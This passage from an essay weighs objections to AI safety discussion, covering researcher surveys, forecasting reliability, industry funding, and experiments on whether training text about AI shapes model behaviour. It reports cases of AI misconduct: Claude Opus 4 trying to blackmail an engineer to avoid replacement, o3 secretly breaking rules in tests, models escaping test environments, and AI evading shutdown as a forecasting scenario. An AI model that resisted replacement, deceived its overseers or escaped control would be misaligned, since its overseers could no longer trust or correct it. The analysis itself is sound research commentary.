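Alexander is careless about who counts as an outsider. He writes that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio had ties to a major AI company, but Hinton spent ten years at Google and, as Alexander himself mentions, left only in 2023. Several of his other examples are former employees, including Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm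 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Former employees like these are unlikely to be marketing OpenAI. But Alexander chose them because they are worried, and people who leave an AI company without such worries rarely make the news.

He also says that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Discounting LeCun's view for that reason would also mean discounting the warnings of Amodei, who has a stake in Anthropic.

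The argument from stupidity is the weakest of the three. Companies often do stupid things, and the plan would look clever if fear did attract investors.

Three discoveries would seriously damage Alexander's case. The first would be private messages showing that executives who publicly warn of the danger laugh about it among themselves. The second would be that the warnings grow stronger before each funding round and weaker whenever a binding law comes to a vote. The third would be that researchers without a financial stake are much less worried than the companies' staff.

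There is a little evidence on whether AI executives say the same things in private as in public. Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. In private, he sounded much as he did on his blog. But a few old emails from one executive can't show what the others think in 2026.

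### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is a survey from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey's 2024 round, whose respondents had all published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts wrongly calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, since its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

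AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the survey method, which has changed little between rounds. In 2023, Grace's team wrote to everyone it could find an address for who had published at any of five major conferences or in one journal, about 20,000 people in all. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, so that people worried about risk would not be especially keen to reply. Respondents received $50, and 15% of those contacted took part.

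Everyone who finished the survey estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person answered one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. One was about future AI advances causing this outcome, another was about human inability to control advanced AI causing it, and the third was about AI advances causing it within 100 years.

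Alexander reports that in 2024 over half gave at least a 10% chance, and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. He thinks current figures would probably be higher. But in 2023 between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the version, so there may have been little or no increase between the two rounds.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for two versions of the question and 10% for the version about losing control, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster and so can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording evidently matters. AI Impacts also cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events,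 such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that the effect would hold up widely, but she admits that many survey respondents may have been thinking of disasters other than literal extinction, so "AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" is a bad summary.

Sceptics also suspect that the people who replied were unusually worried. The suspicion is fair, because only 15% of those invited responded. The best evidence against it is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have thought so little about the subject are not activists or members of a cult devoted to it, but their inattention also makes their answers poor forecasts. The survey is useful for showing that concern extends well beyond the companies and their donors, but much less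 useful for estimating p.

In 2023 the medians for industry and for universities were both at least 5%, so company staff are not the only people who worry. This does not show that the two groups worry equally, so it supports only part of Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned".

O'Donovan and colleagues' results appear to show the opposite. They surveyed researchers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% from people at universities or research organisations. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%. 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how uncertain and divided the field is. Scientific American's *AI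 Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar complaint about the framing of AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of a disaster in 2060 and still worry most about fake videos in this year's election. Safety advocates shouldn't cite the first survey as evidence that extinction is researchers' main worry, nor should sceptics take the second to mean that 97% of researchers think the risk is negligible.

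O'Donovan and colleagues put the response rate of the second survey at 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (4.3%) gave usable responses. The lower figure is the better one to compare with the rate for AI Impacts' own survey, which counts people who reached the last question (14% of those contacted).

Opinion may have moved since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could favour this because of job losses or concentrated power, so the survey doesn't measure how many expect a takeover.

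### Jacob Coxon and the backlash

All four charges came up together in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) also quotes him as saying that executives soften their language for the press to sound sensible, while he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, the companies say less in public than they believe, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing, but both claims rest on his word.

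Within two days, *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) pointed out that such warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. That is weak evidence of a stunt, because someone who sincerely wanted regulation would also speak when it might pass. Stauffer more usefully notes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only six weeks, after nearly three years at OpenAI. Alexander says that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving, but after six weeks most of that must have been pay he would have earned later. Leaving was still a sacrifice, but not the same as handing back money he already had.

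By 25 September, Coxon's thread had been viewed 173 million times, and a campaign against him and other safety advocates was under way. Johnston (2026) investigated who was driving the campaign in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", attacking the evaluation group METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Posts in all nine categories spiked straight after the resignation.

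Many of the loudest accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen's venture capital firm, or political groups with ties to the AI industry, such as Leading the Future. Others had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left and regarded the fears as industry hype. Johnston concludes that the charge of running a paid influence campaign applies to the accusers as well as the people they accuse, and acknowledges that many groups warning about AI are well funded too.

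The analysis shows that people with money at stake spread the backlash, but not that they coordinated it. A thread with that many views would set off a burst of criticism without any plan. Johnston searched for hostile posts and then looked at who had written them, so the results also can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. A matching search for posts that supported Coxon would have shown whether safety organisations behaved the same way.

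Johnston also has a stake, because he founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project in 2025 for information, including its sources of funding. His stake is a reason to check his choice of accounts, but not to ignore what he found. The posts he collected also need checking, but their arguments still deserve consideration. For example, whether liability law can replace regulation is a serious question, and the answer doesn't depend on who paid for the tweet.

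### Tobacco, climate change and the funding of doubt

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, foresaw something like this in a 2018 paper, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*. He compared doubts about superintelligence with doubts companies had promoted about tobacco, global warming and industrial chemicals. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", since a company that can keep the public unsure need not prove its products safe. Baum thought that scepticism about superintelligence was still mostly honest debate. But he expected that AI companies would have a strong profit motive to promote it to avoid regulation, and that the tactic would work because the subject is so uncertain and there are plenty of sincere sceptics to quote.

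Baum was right about the motive and partly right about who would act on it. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers that included Andreessen's firm and Brockman, the OpenAI president who had asked how to win. But Baum's comparison does not fit executives such as Amodei, who warn about their own product. Tobacco companies advertised about lung cancer in the 1950s to dispute its link with smoking.

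The comparison is also unfair to many sceptics. By the time of the tobacco memo, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted the deaths. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so people who doubt the danger are not denying an established result. Calling them merchants of doubt because some doubters take industry money is the genetic fallacy again.

Both sides receive money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. People at two leading AI companies are therefore paying for opposite campaigns, which makes a single corporate plot hard to believe. It also means that either side invites questions about its own funding when it criticizes the other's. AI Impacts, for example, has received money from Open Philanthropy. It replies that its kind of work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please donors,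 but critics object to exactly this easy funding for people who study a danger.

A fair rule is to ask whether a paid speaker would say the same thing if it were false, and then whether anyone else can check it. Andreessen's firm would oppose strict rules whether or not they led to deaths, so his word is weak evidence that they do, but anyone can redo the calculation of how many deaths a delay would cause. A safety institute might lose its grants if the danger turned out to be small, so its staff's private fears are weak evidence too. Its experiments are stronger evidence, provided it publishes enough for a sceptic to repeat them.

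## Answering the claim that the debate is pointless or harmful

Some people trust the motives of everyone who warns about AI and still want them to stop. Some of them think it's impossible to ever determine how large the danger is, or to do anything about it. Others think talking about it makes a disaster more likely. In the test p × r × L > c, all of them put r, the share of the risk that discussion and research can remove, at zero or below.

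### Three ways to support a probability

The best argument that nobody can settle the question comes from Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who gave up the distraction argument, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

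The first is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps judge whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

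Another way is to deduce the probability from a reliable model. This works for asteroids, with some help from induction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Some forecasters have estimated the computing power AGI will need from the number of computations in a human brain, but their assumptions are much less reliable, and their estimates would not show whether people could control AGI.

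That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

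A good track record doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same except that they never go below 1%. When the true chance is one in a million, the second forecaster's estimate is too high by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better, assuming the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, it would take roughly 100,000, which is still more than anyone answers.

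Nobody can show from past scores that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a one in a million risk. Larger estimates are easier to check, because a forecaster who kept giving a 20% chance to disasters that never happened would soon have a poor record. But someone who forecasts elections well may still forecast AI badly, and we lack the past cases needed to check.

People who quote this essay to end the discussion go further than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academic forecasting of AI risk, and they want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. But they reject using those estimates to justify restricting AI development, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. That is a serious argument against coercion on weak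 evidence, but it doesn't apply to discussion, because discussing AI risk doesn't coerce anyone.

### Why ignorance is not reassurance

Not knowing a probability does not make it small. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "so it will be fine".

He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had compared AI with fire and the printing press. Nobody foresaw what those would do, Cowen wrote, and people were right to go ahead with them. Cowen thought existential risk from AI was a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine. He also observed that it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated new world would work, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

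That last point is a good reason to distrust one's own gloom after a long evening of discussion, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Alexander asks what people would think if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The situation would be extremely uncertain, and nobody would find that comforting. Killing everyone might be only one of a hundred things the aliens could want, but that wouldn't make the chance 1%, because we'd have no reason to think all hundred were equally likely.

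Past cases don't help Cowen much either. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but Alexander replies that one could equally compare AI with the arrival of each more intelligent human species, which he says wiped out the one before. He doesn't claim that this comparison is better, only that choosing between them takes an argument and that Cowen gave none.

Alexander then makes his own mistake when he says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone who knows nothing about how AI will turn out would then give 50% to extinction, 50% to paradise and 50% to something in between, which adds up to 150%. Like the list of a hundred alien motives, the rule splits the possibilities evenly without a reason. Alexander refutes a bad reason for calm, but he doesn't justify his own estimate of 33% in the essay.

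Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in its plain form, but they come close when they write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. He accepted that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also do some good if it is high.

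### Acting without a reliable number

Governments often act on risks they cannot measure. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, a figure with no better support than most estimates of AI risk. The following year, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In 1969, NASA quarantined the crew of the first Moon landing for 21 days after they left the Moon, in case they had brought back dangerous microbes. Scientists thought this very unlikely but had no past cases to go by. NASA dropped the precaution after three landings found no sign of life.

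Both measures were cheap, and that is why a good estimate mattered so little. Rearranging the test gives the lowest probability at which a measure is worthwhile:

p > c / (r × L)

Suppose that a scheme for reporting AI incidents means giving up as much good as saving 100 lives would do, and would remove 1% of the risk of extinction. It is worthwhile if that risk is above 100 / (0.01 × 8 billion), or about one in 800,000. Now suppose that a long ban on advanced AI would cause 50 million deaths by delaying cures, and would remove half of the risk. It is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1.25%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament would both support the reporting scheme but disagree about the ban. Unreliable estimates are therefore a much bigger problem for people who want drastic measures than for people who want modest ones.

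The threshold for the reporting scheme depends on a guess about r, and a generous enough guess can justify anything, as in Pascal's mugging. The calculation shows which measures need a good estimate of p, but it can't show that a measure works.

Forecasters can also show how much they don't know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He gives the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. One of the six faces is known to have a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Two are known to be blank, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The difference between the two figures comes from the three hidden faces.

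An expert who says "25%" could mean very different things. One might have firm evidence for a 25% risk and against the other 75%. Another might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% certainty for the risk, 0.3% against it and ignorance about the rest. Plausibility, the upper bound on the risk, would be 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. A minister ought to know which one is speaking. But Lohn's method doesn't settle how the minister should respond to the second expert, since a risk "somewhere between 0.1% and 99.7%" could justify nearly any policy.

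Putting a number on a judgement is useful even when the judgement is poor. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities let people hold forecasters to account and can be used alongside other tools, such as planning for several scenarios. A claim that the danger is "distant" is too vague to be proved wrong. Holding forecasters to account works best for forecasts of AI progress over a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also accept, and hardly at all for forecasts of extinction.

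### What eight weeks of argument changed

If argument could settle the size of the risk, one would expect informed people who argue carefully for weeks to move closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

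The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, but little of that was due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each group could state the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the failure. Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants gave such reasoning more weight and had in mind the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

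The groups also looked for observations by 2030 that would change their minds. The table gives each group's median answers. The sceptics started at about 0.1% and the concerned participants at 25%.

| Observation by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that leading AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
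| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
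| Investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 5% | 0.05% | 12% | 10% |

The first observation was the best one for bringing the groups together. If evaluators found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If they found nothing by the end of 2030, the concerned participants would worry a little less. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The question also requires that models can support themselves and evade a determined attempt to shut them down. OpenAI's models have since escaped from test environments, but the published accounts of the attack on Hugging Face don't show that they could do either.

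Other results are less encouraging. If the alignment researchers changed their minds, the concerned group would cut its estimate by about three-quarters, while the sceptics would not change theirs. Both groups trusted people like themselves. Some answers also depended heavily on how long people thought. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on a version of the question about growing numbers of deaths, their median estimate of the risk rose to 37%. After the longer exercise it was the 17% in the table, lower than their starting estimate, perhaps because some expected such disasters to frighten governments into acting. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as more evidence that the numbers are unreliable.

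The debate is deadlocked partly because people who are nearly certain cannot expect to change their minds much, however open-minded they are. A sceptic's present estimate of the risk has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to anything that would raise it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

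The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the human population, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The sceptics did not think their low estimates made the subject unimportant, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

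The study was small, and Open Philanthropy paid for it and helped choose the concerned participants. The sceptics were willing to spend two weeks' working time on the question, so they may not resemble someone who refuses to discuss it. Still, the study supports a limited version of the "pointless" charge. More debate between well-informed people will probably not produce an agreed probability, though it can produce a list of things that someone then has to watch for. Three participants' reaction to GPT-4 also suggests that public discussion can lower p itself, at least in the opinion of some of the most worried people.

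### "Nothing can be done"

Fatalists accept the danger but think research and rules can't reduce it. Their conclusion follows only if every available measure is useless, so a single measure that works undermines it.

In early 2025, Anthropic tested filters meant to prevent misuse of one of its Claude models. The filters checked both what people asked the model and what it replied. Anthropic then tried 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to extract dangerous information, mainly about chemical weapons. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They made the model refuse only slightly more harmless requests, but increased the computing power needed to run it by about a quarter.

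Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported a measure against misbehaviour by the model itself. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult written rules against deception before acting. In tests where it could secretly break rules or withhold information, the rate at which it did so fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better partly for that reason.

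These results show that r is above zero for some harms from current systems. They don't show that anyone could control a superintelligence, and a fatalist can reasonably say that methods which work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. But that risk is a reason to test the methods on each new generation of systems. Fatalism about control also doesn't rule out choosing not to build a system that nobody can control.

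### Warnings that helped start the race

Other objectors think the discussion has done harm, and their best evidence is the history of the AI companies. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, but the account is plausible. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer rival to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to be more careful still, and each new company sped up the race.

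Nobody knows how much the warnings sped up AI development. Google had the money, the computers and the researchers who invented the design behind today's language models, and it would probably have built something similar eventually. Suppose that the warnings brought dangerous AI forward by three years, and that safety work would have lowered the risk by a tenth in each of those years. The three extra years of work would have reduced the risk to 0.9³, or 73%, of its original level. On those assumptions, the warnings did more good than harm only if the research and rules they inspired cut the risk by more than 27%, and it is quite possible that they have not.

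This would have been a strong argument for silence in 2005, but it is weak now because every large technology company and several governments already know what AGI might be worth. Also, the message that drew founders in was that AGI would be overwhelmingly powerful and that careful people should build it first. Safety advocates can explain the danger without recommending a new company as the solution.

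### Alarm and despair

Frightening people can also make them give up. On April Fools' Day in 2022, Yudkowsky published a half-joking post proposing that since humanity was not going to survive, it should at least try to "die with dignity". A young researcher who believes humanity will not survive has little reason to spend ten years on a difficult problem.

Research on health warnings supports part of the objection. The communication researchers Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed about a hundred studies in 2000 and found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when people also believed they could do something effective. When people felt helpless, strong warnings mostly made them defensive. These results may not fully apply to AI, because an individual can give up smoking but can't do anything comparable about AI.

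They suggest that "we are all going to die, and nothing will stop it" is a bad and overconfident message, but they don't suggest hiding the risk. A speaker can describe the danger, say how uncertain it is, and name something that a listener, a company or a government could do. That is harder to do honestly for someone who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 99%, and who may have to choose between candour and usefulness.

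### Teaching AI to misbehave by writing about it

A stranger objection is that warnings about dangerous AI could help make AI dangerous. Language models train on enormous amounts of internet text, including stories about murderous robots and research papers about deceptive machines. A model that has to act as "an AI assistant" might imitate the AIs described in that text.

Anthropic has found some support for this in its own models. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as tracing this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) suggests that the remedy may be more stories, but about AI that behaves well. Stories about evil AI may also have played a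 part, but Anthropic's technical account puts most of the blame on gaps that Anthropic left in its safety training. That training had not taught Claude what to do in such a situation, so Claude fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on.

A controlled experiment is better evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only the text about AI. The first model's training data was ordinary internet text. The second's was the same kind of text, filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two models' data was ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

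Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two actions to choose from, one aligned and one misaligned. One set of questions came from articles about AI safety, and the invented documents covered the situations in it. A second set came from textbooks. The documents did not cover that set, so it tested whether anything the models learned carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

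| What the model read about AI | Questions the documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI did make the models choose better, so the objection has some support. But the bad stories had only a small effect. Random choices would score 50%, so a score of 51% does not show a tendency to misbehave, even after training on thousands of documents about each kind of situation. The bad stories made no difference on questions those documents did not cover. The good stories had a far larger effect than removing the subject.

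The results after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe, are also some evidence against the objection. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad stories only towards the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

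These models were small and far less capable than the best ones, and multiple-choice questions can't show what a capable agent would do. The filter also removed science fiction, news and safety research together, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from people discussing AI safety.

Later training can override what a model learned from background documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models of up to 110 billion parameters choose crews for imaginary trading ships. In one test, they trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed an ethical charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the process with 164 of the examples (2%)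 changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile than they look. Most of the safety examples Tice and colleagues used in post-training dealt with things like toxic language and dangerous requests, and seldom contradicted what the models had read about AI seeking power. Baines and colleagues added examples that contradicted it directly. What a model reads about AI therefore seems to matter most in situations its later training doesn't cover, which fits Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail. Baines and colleagues warn that companies may use better methods than theirs, so the comparison is tentative.

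In response, developers can filter their data, add better examples and train models for the situations that matter, none of which requires the public to stop talking. Many of the good stories described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so a model can evidently be trained on text about the danger without becoming worse. Writers who want to help can describe AI systems that behave well under pressure, and researchers might keep the details of how they monitor models out of public text. If everyone stopped discussing the danger, it would do little anyway, because the films and novels already exist.

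### The doomed rock climber

The last argument is that safety work itself is dangerous. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. They argue that safety measures may likewise let AI become more powerful before it fails, making the failure worse.

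1. A serious AI failure will happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They think the obvious replies do not solve it.

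Some optimists say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Critics answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Other optimists hope to limit the damage when a failure comes. Critics reply that these efforts have the same weaknesses, and that some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone. A third argument is that people learn from failures. Critics accept this but doubt that the lessons would spread fast enough. They add that if people learn best from small failures, preventing those failures does harm.

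The argument is stronger than it first seems. Let D₁ be the damage from an early failure without the safety measure, D₂ the damage from a later failure with it, and q the probability that the measure prevents a serious failure altogether. The measure reduces the expected damage if

(1 − q) × D₂ < D₁

If the early failure would kill 20,000 people and the later one 40,000, the measure needs more than a 50% chance of preventing failure for good. If the later one would kill two million, it needs more than a 99% chance, which few safety measures could provide.

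But the formula counts only the first failure. A climber who breaks her ankle stops climbing, but an AI company that has a disaster may pay the fine and carry on, in which case the early failure adds 20,000 deaths without preventing the later ones. Cappelen and colleagues make the same point with a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Someone who can save only the village should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. Their argument works only if early failures make people stop or change course.

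Early failures sometimes do prompt people to act. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and Amodei gave it as one of his reasons for slowing down. If OpenAI had prevented that attack with a safeguard that only worked on weak models, the world might have learned about the problem later and after more harm. So the argument that preventing early failures removes useful warnings does count against safety measures that suppress visible failures and leave the cause in place, such as training a model not to mention a bad plan in its written reasoning. It also counts against using modest safety results to reassure investors, since Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI that seems safe will attract more money and so become dangerous sooner.

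This argument doesn't count against measures that reveal failures while they are small, such as outside testing and incident reports, or against measures that stop AI from becoming more capable. Cappelen and colleagues say that anyone who accepts their reasoning might favour a ban on some kinds of AI research, or restrictions on hardware. Governments could not agree on either without discussing AI safety at length.

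## Holding the conversation and knowing when to stop

Supporters of a ban, or even of a modest scheme for reporting AI incidents, need to persuade people who now think discussing AI safety is a waste of time. There is a sensible order for talking to them.

1. Ask what they mean by AI safety, and what they want people to stop doing.
2. Restate the objection until they accept the wording.
3. Ask what would change their mind, and answer the same question in return.
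4. Answer that one point and leave the others alone.
5. Concede whatever is right in the objection.
6. Agree on what follows, even if it is only one practical measure.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence on people who refuse to discuss AI, though researchers have tested some of the steps on other topics. The studies about AI are mostly several years old and mainly show how little to expect from a single conversation.

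### How far people have moved

In 2016 Scott Alexander assigned more than 3,000 readers of his blog one of five essays, based on the last digit of their birth dates. Four essays argued that AI could be dangerous. The fifth, about whether people live in a computer simulation, was a placebo. Concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale (Alexander, 2016, *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*). The four essays did better than the placebo, but none was clearly better than the others. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

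The participants liked Alexander's writing, and 60% of them already knew the debate fairly well. One suggested that some had raised their answers out of politeness. About a third did not return for the second survey, so the result after a month describes only those who did. The experiment still showed where doubts lay. Before reading, participants gave 6.8 out of 10 to the claim that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity, but only 5.7 to the claim that anyone would build human-level AI before 2100. An advocate who spent the conversation on how a takeover might work would have been arguing for a claim that many of them already believed.

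Conversation may change people's beliefs more than reading does. Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022 about the risks of advanced AI and put the main arguments to them. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The five-minute texts in Field's survey had no significant effect. But Gates's interviewees were judging changes in their own beliefs, there was no comparison group, and "a lasting effect" could be small or could mean more doubt.

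Public debate has a worse record. In Toronto on 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, arguing that AI research poses an existential threat. Beforehand, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point swing to the sceptics, which leaves 64% in favour. A figure of 61% also circulated soon after the event.

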